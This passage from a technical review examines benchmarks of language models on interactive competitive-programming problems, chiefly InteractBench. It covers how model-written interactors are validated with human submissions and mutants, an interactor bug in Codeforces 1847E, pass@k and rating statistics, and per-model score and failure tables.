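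The paper says this method has "zero false positives", meaning it never accepts a wrong program. This is true only if Codeforces' own verdict is the standard. Official tests can have gaps too, as gelastropod's counterexample to the IOI model solution suggests.

The main difficulty with judging solutions on Codeforces is the number of submissions. Quan and colleagues tested 33 models on 387 problems with up to eight attempts at each, which allows for as many as 102,168 submissions. They chose eight partly to avoid burdening the site and its other users. Zou and colleagues object that evaluations with thousands of submissions can overload such platforms. Codeforces restricts automated submission, but Quan and colleagues say they followed its terms. They held back their submission software and planned to ask Codeforces for permission before releasing it, so anyone repeating the test from the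 paper alone would have to write their own bot.

Submitting programs to the site also reveals little about why a solver failed. Quan and colleagues use the site's status only to see whether it accepted the program. To distinguish wrong answers from exceeded query limits, a benchmark needs the transcript, which it gets by running the interactor itself.

### Running the organisers' own judge

Most informatics olympiads publish their complete tests after the contest. Zou and colleagues collected 403 problems, 23 of them interactive, from 72 contests in 14 olympiads, with an average of 60 tests per problem. Anyone with the files can run the evaluation offline as often as they like.

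Official problem files are the best source for interactive problems when they exist, because the interactor comes from the people who set the problem. The benchmark team still has to connect the interactor to its own harness, and the files may be incomplete. Where an official site lacked tests, Zou and colleagues took them from CSES, an online judge. Where official solutions were missing or invalid, they took five perfect-scoring user submissions from LibreOJ, another judge.

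They checked their judging software and the downloaded tests by running the official solutions. This catches a judge that wrongly rejects correct programs, but not one that accepts incorrect ones, because a judge that accepted every program would also pass. Running solutions known to be wrong would catch the second kind of error.

Another disadvantage of published tests is that models may have seen them in training. To reduce this risk, Zou and colleagues use only contests from 2023 onwards.

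The larger limitation is that a benchmark restricted to olympiad packages would have far fewer problems. Of InteractBench's 322 problems, 220 come from Codeforces, which doesn't release its tests. Another 61 come from ICPC contests, 24 from the IOI and 17 from the Japanese site AtCoder.

### How InteractBench writes its own

Judging a new interactive problem requires two programs. A generator produces the hidden data for each test, and an interactor reads the data and answers the solver's queries. Li and colleagues have language models write both from the problem statement, then use solver programs with known verdicts to decide whether the two are good enough.

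GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview first draft candidate test generators, and GPT-5.2 then picks the one that best meets the written requirements. The chosen generator takes a number called a seed and always produces the same test from the same seed, so the team can recreate its 100 tests for each task exactly. The prompt specifies hand-made corner cases for the lowest seeds and a mixture of random and deliberately difficult cases for the rest.

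The same two models then draft interactors that read the generator's format. The interactor for the stolen books problem stores the three stolen numbers and answers each query with the XOR of those in the requested interval, so it never has to represent 10^18 books. The models write an adaptive interactor only if the problem statement allows one.

Next comes the test that decides whether a candidate is acceptable. For each task, Li and colleagues assemble 45 programs:

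| Programs | Number | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Human submissions that the official judge accepted | 15 | Accept all |
| Human submissions that the official judge rejected | 15 | Reject all |
| Deliberately broken programs | 15 | Reject all |

A single mismatch sends the candidate back, and the adjudicator cannot override the result. Checking one candidate can take 4,500 exchanges (45 programs on 100 tests), but the harness runs them offline, without a contest site.

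When a candidate fails, the models get feedback based on the recorded exchanges and try again. The repair may involve either program, because the generator can also cause a mismatch, for example if none of the 100 tests exposes a wrong submission. If a task is still unresolved after three rounds, experienced competitive programmers correct the generator and interactor by hand. This happened for 31 of the 322 tasks.

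Finally, Li and colleagues checked their verdicts against those of the contest sites. Where the rules allowed it, they submitted up to five model-written solutions per task by hand. This came to at most 1,610 submissions, far fewer than the 51,520 programs in the main experiment, in which 16 model configurations each wrote 10 programs per task.

### How varied are 100 tests?

Li and colleagues print the whole generator for the stolen books, so readers can see what the 100 tests contain. If the generator uses its default settings and seeds 1 to 100, the tests are less varied than one might expect from 100 tests.

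The first test has n = 3. In every other test, n is within a million of 10^18. A solver that fails only for n = 10, say, would pass every test.

The stolen books also repeat. From seed 4 on, the generator has a 50% chance of choosing 1, the largest power of two that is at most n, and the number just below that power. That power is 2^59 for every n in these tests, so the stolen books are 1, 2^59 − 1 and 2^59 in about half of them.

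These three numbers XOR to 2^60 − 2, not to zero as a comment in the code states, so they don't test the difficult branch described earlier. The generator reaches that branch in other ways in about a quarter of the tests, so a solver that can't handle a total of zero would still fail. One of these tests is the case that GPT-4.1's program failed.

This is one of 322 generators and may not be typical. But it passed the checks, which shows that a suite can reject all 30 known wrong programs for a task and still leave most input sizes untested.

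### What the broken programs are for

The 15 rejected human submissions may all be wrong in the same few ways. They may also all follow the protocol, in which case they would not test whether the interactor enforces it. Li and colleagues therefore have a model make small changes to existing solutions, usually accepted ones, so that each should fail. Software testers call such altered programs mutants.

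Some mutants follow the protocol and stay within the query budget but contain faulty logic. The model may make a program reverse the direction of a search, misread a reply, shift a threshold by one, leave out a necessary kind of query, or stop early and guess. These programs test whether the interactor checks the answer properly.

A small change to the k-th zero solution can expose a careless check. Suppose the hidden array is 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, where the third zero is in cell 7. A correct binary search moves left when the number of zeros up to the midpoint is at least 3. A mutant that moves left only when the number is greater than 3 sends the same three queries as the correct search, gets counts of 1, 2 and 3, moves right each time and answers 8. Cell 8 contains the fourth zero, so an interactor that checked only whether the named cell contains a zero would accept the mutant.

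Other mutants break the protocol or exceed the query limit. The prompt specifies one violation, as small as possible: an argument out of range by one, a malformed command, one query too many, or output after the exchange should have ended. In the k-th zero problem, such a program might send "? 1 9" for an array of 8 cells, or make 21 queries when the limit is 20, and might still name the right cell. These mutants test whether the interactor and harness enforce the rules in addition to checking the answer.

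Mutants also have a weakness. No official judge has ruled on them, and a small change sometimes leaves a program correct. If a harmless mutant entered the pool, the procedure would require the interactor to reject a correct program. The 15 accepted human submissions provide some protection, because one of them might fail if a repair meant to reject a mutant made the interactor too strict. Li and colleagues therefore rerun the human submissions after each such repair.

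### When "cannot be determined" is the right answer

Codeforces problem 1847E, *Made in Heaven*, is one of the 31 tasks that needed experts. The interactor hides n whole numbers, each from 1 to 4, where n is between 3 and 5,000. The solver names three different positions. If the numbers there can be the sides of a triangle with a positive area, the interactor returns 16 times the square of that area. If not, it returns 0. For sides a, b and c, the nonzero reply is

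```
(a + b + c)(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b)
```

The solver can make at most 5,500 queries. It must then give the whole array, or answer −1 if no number of queries could determine it.

Suppose the hidden array is 1, 1, 1, 2. Four positions allow four possible queries, so the solver can make them all. The three ones form a triangle, and the reply is 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3. Every query that includes the last position returns 0, because sides of 1, 1 and 2 lie flat (1 + 1 = 2). Those queries would also return 0 if the last number were 4, because the sides would not meet.

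| Positions queried | Reply for 1, 1, 1, 2 | Reply for 1, 1, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |

No solver can tell these arrays apart, so −1 is the correct answer for both. The first interactor rejected that answer because its code treated an array of four or more numbers as determinable whenever any three of them formed a triangle. The three ones form a triangle, but knowing them doesn't determine the fourth number.

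The same mistake affects arrays whose order is uncertain. In the array 1, 2, 3, 4, only 2, 3 and 4 can form the sides of a triangle. Swapping the last two numbers doesn't change any reply, so the solver can't determine their order.

This mattered in practice because ordinary correct solutions answer −1. A typical solution lists all the arrays consistent with the replies and prints −1 unless there is exactly one. The faulty interactor would fail such a program on any ambiguous array of four or more numbers in which three of the numbers form a triangle.

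The experts replaced the assumption with a direct search for a second array that gives the same replies. The new code tries replacing one number with another value and swapping two different numbers. If either change leaves every possible reply the same, the array is ambiguous and the interactor accepts −1. For 1, 1, 1, 2, the code finds that replacing the 2 with a 4 changes none of the replies. The interactor still rejects −1 for an array that the solver could determine.

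If the code finds such a change, the array is ambiguous, because the changed array is the second possibility. But some ambiguous arrays might differ from their alternatives only by more complicated changes, which the code doesn't try. Li and colleagues therefore checked all 349,504 arrays of length 3 to 9. The two kinds of change were enough to detect all 2,139 ambiguous arrays.

The contest allows arrays of up to 5,000 numbers, and the paper doesn't explain why it stops at 9, but 9 is enough. In any array of nine or more numbers, at least one value occurs three or more times, and a query on three equal numbers reveals their value. If that value is 2, 3 or 4, the solver can query two of these numbers together with each remaining position. Each reply identifies the number at that position, so the solver can determine the whole array. Otherwise, only 1 occurs three or more times, and at most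 six numbers are not ones. Removing surplus ones until nine numbers remain doesn't change which arrays the solver can tell apart, so the check at length 9 covers every longer array too.

The counts also show why random tests would rarely reveal this error. There are 84 ambiguous arrays among the 256 of length 4, but only 747 among the 262,144 of length 9, or about one in 350, and the proportion keeps falling as arrays get longer. A generator that chose long arrays at random would almost never produce a test on which −1 is correct.

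### AutoCode: choose the best of three

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) describes a simpler procedure that needs no human submissions. It starts from a reference solution, a program that solves the problem correctly. A language model makes mutants of this program by swapping "<" and "≤", changing a number by one, or removing a check. The model also writes three candidate interactors, and each one runs against the reference solution and all the mutants.

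Candidates that accept the reference solution rank above those that reject it. Among those that accept it, the one that rejects the most mutants wins. For example, a candidate that accepts the reference and rejects 8 of 10 mutants beats one that accepts the reference and rejects 6. It also beats one that rejects all 10 mutants but also rejects the reference.

The paper's example of a mutant comes from a Codeforces problem about a hidden tree, a network of n points with exactly one path between any two. The solver names two points, and the interactor returns a point halfway along the path between them, or as near to halfway as possible. The reference solution labels each group of points it has already connected, and compares two points' labels to check whether they share a group. The mutant compares a point's number with a label instead. It works on the sample in the problem statement but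 fails on many other trees, so an interactor with only easy tests would accept it.

Ranking is a weaker requirement than InteractBench's. As the algorithm is written, it returns the best of the three candidates even if none accepts the reference solution, and it includes no repair round or expert. Mutants that are still correct could also distort the ranking. Suppose one such mutant for the stolen books sends "xor 7 7", and one candidate wrongly refuses intervals that contain a single book. That candidate rejects one more mutant than a faultless one would, so it wins if the reference solution never sends such a query.

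Zhou and colleagues tested the complete AutoCode system on 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones, with 33 model-written programs for each. It agreed with Codeforces on 98.7% of the verdicts. It accepted 1.3% of the programs that Codeforces had rejected, and rejected 1.2% of those that Codeforces had accepted. The paper gives no separate figure for interactive problems, and its larger test, on 7,538 problems, includes no interactive problems.

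Overall agreement of 98.7% is compatible with much lower agreement on interactive problems. If these were as common as Li and colleagues found in CodeElo (4.2%), there would be about 30 among the 720 problems, accounting for 990 of the 23,760 verdicts. The system got about 309 verdicts wrong. If all of those were on interactive problems, agreement there would be only about 69%. This is unlikely, but the published numbers do not exclude it. For comparison, a judge that rejected every program would agree with about 75% of the verdicts, since Codeforces accepted only a quarter of the programs.

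### How much do 30 matching verdicts prove?

An InteractBench interactor that agrees with all 30 human verdicts is unlikely to use the wrong message format, set the query budget far too low or give false replies to common queries. With any of these mistakes, the 15 accepted programs would probably not pass all 100 tests each. The 15 rejected programs show that the tests catch at least some real mistakes in programs. This agreement is much better evidence than running one official solution.

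The models revise each interactor until it matches these 30 verdicts, so the match is a condition for entering the benchmark and does not measure the interactor's accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require programs that played no part in the revisions.

The sample is also small. An interactor that wrongly rejects one in ten correct programs would still pass all 15 accepted submissions about 21% of the time, if those submissions were a random sample of correct programs. The models can also submit several candidates, which increases the chance that a faulty one gets through.

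Correct submissions may be too similar to expose a fault in the interactor. In the k-th zero example, every query starts at cell 1. If a faulty interactor ignored the left end of the interval and always added up the cells from 1, fifteen solvers that query this way would all pass. A correct solver that asked about cells 5 to 8 would get 4 instead of 1, conclude that there are no zeros there, and fail.

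The benchmark exists to judge model-written solvers, which may send queries that no human-written program in the pool sent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview wrote the interactors and are also evaluated on the benchmark. If a model misreads a statement the same way when writing both the interactor and the solver, the interactor could accept a wrong solution. The human verdicts make this less likely but can't rule it out for unusual cases.

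The later comparison with the contest sites addresses this concern most directly, since it uses model-written programs and takes place after construction. Li and colleagues say it verified that the verdicts were consistent. They do not report how many programs they submitted, how many tasks these covered or whether they found any disagreements, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate an error rate. If they had submitted all 1,610 programs and found no disagreements, the average error rate on such programs would probably be below 0.2%.

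The comparisons also cover only acceptance and rejection, so they do not show that the harness reports the right reason for a failure, such as a protocol violation or a wrong answer.

A few faulty interactors would not change the overall scores much. Each task contributes about 0.3 percentage points, so if three interactors rejected every correct solver, no model would lose more than one point. Conclusions about a single problem or a small category are more vulnerable, because one faulty interactor could account for much of the result.

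## How well do models solve interactive problems?

The most detailed scores come from InteractBench, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They tested 16 model configurations, all from 2025. On an average attempt, the best configuration, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, solved 55.4% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 54.2%, and no other configuration solved more than a third.

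### How the scores work

Each model received the problem statement and a short instruction explaining that the problem was interactive and that the program should flush its output after every query. The model wrote a complete C++ program without running any code. The program counted as a solution only if it passed every test.

A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, so Li and colleagues sampled several programs for each problem. If c of the n sampled programs are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k programs is correct is

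```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With two correct programs out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A model's score is the average over all the problems.

The paper reports that n was 10, but the published scores suggest that it was 5. With ten programs per problem, the sum of a model's pass@1 values over the easy problems could be any multiple of 0.1. All 16 easy-tier scores correspond to sums that are multiples of 0.2, which would be expected with five programs per problem but very unlikely with ten. When n and k are both 5, pass@5 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once. A smaller n would not bias the scores, but it would make them slightly noisier.

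The scores also seem to cover only 298 of the benchmark's 322 problems. Li and colleagues list 85 easy, 162 medium and 75 hard problems, but every published pass@5 score works out to a whole number of problems if the totals are instead 76, 155 and 67. Those totals are lower by 9, 7 and 8, exactly the numbers of easy, medium and hard IOI tasks.

kmsgk, in *InteractBench Dataset*, the description that accompanies the released files, lists 298 standard problems in one file and 24 IOI-style problems in another. The likely explanation is therefore that the scores leave out the IOI tasks. If so, they describe problems that use standard input and output, and give no information about grader-linked tasks.

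### From easy problems to hard ones

Experienced programmers sorted the problems into three difficulty tiers based on the statement, the expected solution and, where available, contest statistics. The table gives pass@1 for each tier, then pass@5 for the hard tier and for all problems. All figures are percentages.

| Configuration | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Hard, pass@5 | All, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
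| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.3 | 51.2 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 34.0 | 54.2 | 49.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.5 | 27.6 | 10.4 | 33.2 | 23.9 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 | 25.9 | 9.2 | 30.5 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.1 | 19.9 | 7.8 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.2 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 30.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.8 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 6.0 | 31.2 |
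| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.8 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 14.8 | 6.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.3 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.3 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 10.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
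| Qwen3-32B-NonThinking | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-NonThinking | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.7 |

The models differ most clearly on hard problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scores about 80% as high as Gemini 3 Pro Preview on easy problems, but only 28% as high on hard ones.

The order of the top two models, Gemini and GPT-5.2, is uncertain. Gemini's overall pass@1 score is 1.2 percentage points higher, a difference of three to four problems out of 298, and GPT-5.2 is ahead on medium problems. Gemini's lead is clearer when each model gets five attempts per problem. It solved 224 problems at least once, compared with 210 for GPT-5.2. Half of that lead comes from the 67 hard problems, of which Gemini solved 40 and GPT-5.2 solved 33.

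The two kinds of score together also show how reliably a model repeats a success. GPT-5.2's hard-tier pass@1 equals an average of 22.8 problems solved per attempt, so it succeeded in about 69% of attempts on the 33 hard problems it solved at least once. Gemini succeeded in about 61% of attempts on the 40 it solved at least once. Qwen3-32B solved three hard problems, each in only one of five attempts. A user benefits from five attempts only if something can identify the correct program, as a judge's verdict does here.

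Claude Opus 4.5 scored surprisingly low, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, even though it came out in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Invalid C++ is part of the reason, since compile errors make up about a fifth of its failures, compared with about 3% for the two leaders. But even if every program that failed to compile had been correct, Claude would have solved only about 33% of the problems per attempt.

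### The effect of reasoning

Twelve of the configurations are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three models appear both with and without this step, so the effect of reasoning can be compared within the same model.

| Model | pass@1 without reasoning | pass@1 with reasoning | pass@5 without reasoning | pass@5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.8% | 33.2% | 26.2% | 51.3% |
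| Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 12.1% |

Reasoning roughly doubled DeepSeek's scores. Its largest relative gain was on hard problems, where it solved 16 at least once with reasoning and four without. The two Qwen models started much lower and improved by larger factors, but Qwen3-14B still solved no hard problems.

DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning solved more problems per attempt than any of the Qwen3 models did with reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for a weaker model. The comparison also does not show whether reasoning helps with planning queries in particular, because it may make a model better at all kinds of programming problems.

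### Which kinds of problem are hardest?

Li and colleagues divide the problems into seven categories. A problem can belong to several, so the counts add up to far more than 298. The last four columns show pass@1 as a percentage.

| Category | What the solver deals with | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, all | GPT-5.2, all | Gemini 3 Pro, hard | GPT-5.2, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | A hidden network, or a target hidden in a known one | 88 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 |
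| Search | A range or set that shrinks with each reply | 113 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| Greedy | An answer built in steps that it can't take back | 69 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| Bit | Replies that carry very little, such as yes or no | 45 | 61.3 | 56.9 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Data structures | An order or grouping that it must update after each reply | 76 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 36.4 | 30.9 |
| Math | Replies that follow an arithmetic or geometric rule | 125 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
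| Game | Replies chosen to be as unhelpful as the rules allow | 35 | 48.0 | 56.6 | 46.7 | 43.3 |

The paper calls graph problems the dominant bottleneck. For the two leading models, this is mainly true of the hard ones. On easy graph problems they scored 71.3% and 75.7%, not far from their averages for all easy problems. On hard graph problems they scored 22.0% and 19.0%, compared with 36.7% and 34.0% for all hard problems. Hidden networks may be especially difficult because the solver has to choose each query while knowing only part of the structure. However, there were only 20 hard graph problems. The next three models in the overall ranking also did worse on them than on hard problems in general, but all the models attempted the same 20, which may just be harder than other problems in the tier.

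The paper also describes bit problems as comparatively easy for all the models. They are the best category for both leaders, but nine of the 16 configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, have a lower pass@1 on bit problems than on graph problems. Among hard problems, bit is Gemini's second-worst category.

Li and colleagues conclude that the leading models have complementary strengths, with Gemini especially strong on graph problems and GPT-5.2 on games. The evidence for this is thin. On an average attempt, GPT-5.2 leads by three of the 35 game problems, and Gemini leads by about two of the 88 graph problems. With five attempts, however, Gemini solved 62 of the graph problems and GPT-5.2 solved 52.

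### Language and memorised solutions

Using C++ rather than another language made little difference to the strongest model in Li and colleagues' language test. GPT-5.2 solved 54.2% of the problems in C++, 55.0% in Python, 56.4% in Java and 55.0% in Go, with relaxed time limits for Python and Java. The language mattered more for weaker models. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning solved 14.8% in C++ and 6.0% in Python, but its Python score rose to 13.1% when the prompt included a template for reading and writing messages.

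Models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, since most of the problems come from Codeforces, where solutions are public after a contest. To check for this, Li and colleagues calculated the average pass@1 of six configurations on problems released in or after a given year, and moved that year forward. If a model had memorised problems up to some date, its score might drop sharply once the starting year passed that date. The scores changed only gradually.

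This is a weak test because each average also includes all later problems. Suppose each of ten years has the same number of problems, and a model solves 60% of those from the first nine years but only 30% from the last. The average would start at 57% and still be 50% with three years left, then fall to 45% with two years left and 30% with one. The sharp drop would appear only at the end, where few problems remain and the average is least reliable. The result is evidence against a large effect in the middle of the period, but it does not rule out memorisation.

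### An earlier result: o4-mini-high on 21 problems

An earlier benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), compared interactive problems directly with other kinds. It rated models on the scale that Codeforces uses for human contestants. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had the highest overall rating, 2116, which placed it in the top 1.5% of contestants. Its rating on interactive problems was only around 1500, slightly above DeepSeek R1's overall rating of 1442, which was in the top 18%. The other models also did poorly on interactive problems.

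The rating takes account of how difficult each problem is. If a problem has difficulty d and a contestant has rating r, the contestant's chance of solving it is

```
π = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))
```

A model whose rating r equals a problem's difficulty rating d has a 50% chance of solving it. When r is 400 points lower than d, the chance is 1 in 11. Zheng and colleagues estimate r from which problems the model solved and a prior, an initial assumption about where ratings usually lie. Without the prior, the best fit would be the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number.

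The benchmark's 21 interactive problems have an average difficulty of 2152, with a standard deviation of 643. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, a contestant rated 2116 should solve about 10 of the 21, and one rated 1500 about 4. So the fall of roughly 600 points corresponds to solving about six fewer problems.

The uncertainty of the rating also follows from the formula. Leaving out the prior, the standard error is

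```
SE = 400 / (ln 10 × √(sum of π(1 − π) over the problems))
```

A problem gives the most information about a contestant who has an even chance of solving it, because π(1 − π) is then at its maximum of 1/4. If the contestant had an even chance on all 21 problems, the standard error would be 76 points. But many of the problems are so hard or so easy for a contestant rated 1500 that their results are nearly certain in advance and add little information. With the normal distribution above, the standard error is about 150 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 1200 to 1800. The prior would narrow this range somewhat but also pull the estimate towards the assumed average.

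The overall rating of 2116 is about four standard errors above 1500, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues rated the models on many types of problem, and the lowest of many ratings tends to be low partly by luck, but this effect would not normally produce a gap this large. The size of the weakness is much less certain and could plausibly be 300 points or 900.

The set-up also gave models less help than InteractBench's. Every problem came with the same short prompt, which asked for a C++ solution and mentioned the time and memory limits but not queries or flushing. Models had to work out from the problem statement alone that their programs would need to interact. The low rating may therefore partly reflect missing instructions. The rating of about 1500 is for o4-mini-high, but the paper also describes odd behaviour on interactive problems by a different model,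 o3-mini-high.

### Scores that do not separate interactive problems

Two other benchmarks run interactive problems, but their published results show little about how models do on them. Quan and colleagues report CodeElo results for 16 problem types with at least 30 examples each, and CodeElo has too few interactive problems to qualify. Zou and colleagues break down their main LiveOIBench results by 15 algorithm types, such as sorting and graph theory, without a separate column for interactive tasks.

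Overall ratings on LiveCodeBench Pro have risen a long way since o4-mini-high. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, an unofficial leaderboard, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. These ratings can't show whether models are still weak on interactive problems, because those problems count for so little in the total.

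## Do models fail at the interaction or at the algorithm?

A model can fail an interactive problem because it has no method for finding the answer, or because its program sends too many queries or breaks the protocol. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues turned 150 InteractBench problems into batch problems. Each program received the hidden data through standard input at the start, and the same validation rules applied to its final answer. GPT-5.2's pass@1 was 76.7% on the batch versions and 51.1% on the interactive versions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 56.0% on the batch versions and 31.3% on the interactive versions.

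Li and colleagues conclude that hidden information adds difficulty beyond that of the algorithm. The scores show that the problems are harder when the data are hidden, but it is less clear that the two versions require the same algorithm.

### What the batch version removes

All figures in the table are percentages of all runs, successful ones included.

| Model | pass@1, interactive | pass@1, batch | Wrong answers, interactive | Wrong answers, batch |
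|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1 | 76.7 | 31 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.0 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 56 | 44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.6 | 9.3 | 64 | 72 |
| Qwen3-14B-NonThinking | 1.1 | 18.0 | 53 | 57 |

For the first three models, about half of the improvement comes from fewer wrong answers, and most of the rest comes from fewer protocol errors and budget overruns. The Qwen3-14B configurations gave more wrong answers in the batch version, probably because programs that would have broken the protocol now got as far as answering.

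The batch scores seem to come from one program per problem, since GPT-5.2 failed 35 of the 150 problems and the published shares of its failures are all multiples of 1/35. A sample of 150 programs gives its score a margin of error of about 7 points either way, much less than the 26-point gap.

Qwen3-14B did better with reasoning on the interactive problems, but on the batch problems it solved 14 with reasoning and 27 without. The batch difference is only about two standard errors, so luck may explain part of it. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues), which tested ten models on three datasets, also found that rankings often change greatly when models have to ask for information. But there the model itself questions a simulated user about an incompletely described task, whereas in InteractBench the finished program sends the queries.

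The main difficulty with the batch comparison is that in many interactive problems the hidden data are the answer. Contest users submit test cases against each other's programs in a "hack format", which writes out the hidden data. For the number-guessing problem in MikeMirzayanov's guide, a commenter explains that this format consists of just the hidden number, so a batch solver given the file would only have to copy the number.

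Li and colleagues describe the rules of eleven tasks in detail. In five of them, the hidden data are the answer or very close to it. The test file for the stolen books problem lists the three stolen numbers. Three other tasks ask for a hidden permutation, a hidden expression and a hidden sequence of numbers. In the fifth, *Made in Heaven*, the solver could copy the hidden array but would still have to decide whether −1 was the right answer.

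Another five tasks would need only a short calculation. For example, a batch solver would sort the list to find the strongest applicants in a hidden ranking, and in the video-game problem it would follow the pipes and add up the coins. The eleventh task has no hidden data to give the solver, because its interactor is adaptive and its test file contains only the size of the range.

These eleven tasks are illustrations, not a random sample, and the paper doesn't list the 150 problems in the comparison. GPT-5.2 still gave wrong answers to 28 of them, so either some were difficult even with the data or the changed format confused the model. There is some evidence of confusion, because nine programs by the other four configurations exceeded the query budget in the batch version, although a program that has the data doesn't need to send queries.

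The 26-point gain therefore measures how much GPT-5.2's programs benefit from knowing the hidden data, and it probably overstates how much they lose by having to exchange messages. In the k-th zero problem, binary search is both the query strategy and the algorithm, and a batch solver doesn't need it because it already has the hidden data.

A more informative experiment would remove one difficulty at a time. Researchers could keep the data hidden but lift the query limit, which would show how many failures the limit causes. They could also test whether the solver can infer the answer from a fixed set of queries and replies that determine it. Li and colleagues have published their problem and test files, so others could repeat the original comparison using only problems that are still hard to solve once the hidden data are revealed.

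### How the harness labels a failure

The harness gives each failed run one label. When several could apply, it uses the one that comes first in this order:

| Order | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compile error | The code is not valid in its language |
| 1 | Runtime error | The run crashes or breaks off |
| 1 | Time or memory limit exceeded (two labels) | The solver uses too much processor time or memory |
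| 1 | Idle | The exchange stalls until the limit on elapsed time ends it |
| 2 | Protocol error | The solver sends a message that the rules don't allow |
| 3 | Budget overrun | The solver sends too many queries |
| 4 | Wrong answer | The solver keeps to the rules and the budget, but its answer is incorrect |

If a program exceeds its budget and then names the wrong cell, the failure counts as a budget overrun. If the program also sends a malformed query, the failure counts as a protocol error. Li and colleagues call protocol errors, budget overruns and idle runs interaction-specific, and treat wrong answers as errors in the algorithm.

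The next table gives each label's share of a model's failed runs, in percent. "Other" combines compile errors, runtime errors and the two resource limits.

| Configuration | Wrong answer | Protocol error | Budget overrun | Idle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 62.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 15.8 | 10.1 | 1.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.7 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
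| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 40.1 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.9 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-NonThinking | 52.4 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 19.3 |

Wrong answers are the most common type of failure for every model. The three interaction-specific labels cover about 28% of GPT-5.2's failures, or 13% of all its runs. If all of those runs had succeeded, its pass@1 would have risen from 54% to 67%.

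GPT-OSS-120B is the exception, with idle runs making up 40% of its failures and about 30% of all its runs. If those runs had succeeded as often as its others, its pass@1 would have been about 36% instead of 25%, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. This estimate assumes the idle runs weren't mainly on harder problems.

### Do stronger models overrun their budgets more often?

Budget overruns make up a larger share of failures for the two leading models than for any other. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models can follow the protocol but fail to manage the budget, whereas weaker ones often fail before establishing a working exchange of queries and replies.

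That is part of the explanation, but the shares also depend on how often a model fails in other ways. GPT-5.2 exceeded the budget in about 4.6% of all its runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 5.3%, GPT-4.1 in 6.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 6.9%. Overruns look less important for GPT-4.1 only because it has so many other failures.

The leading models exceed the query budget more often than the Qwen3 models, which did so in about 2% to 4% of runs. A program can stay within the budget by failing early, as Li and colleagues suggest, or by giving up and guessing. GPT-4.1's program for the stolen books problem gave up and guessed, so its failure was labelled "wrong answer", although the cause was a poor choice of queries.

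### Where the labels mislead

GPT-4.1's guess is one of several cases in which the "wrong answer" label is misleading about the cause. In the applicant-ranking task, the solver's comparisons must prove that its chosen group is the only possible one. A solver that names the right group without enough evidence also gets "wrong answer", so the label can mean that the solver made too few comparisons.

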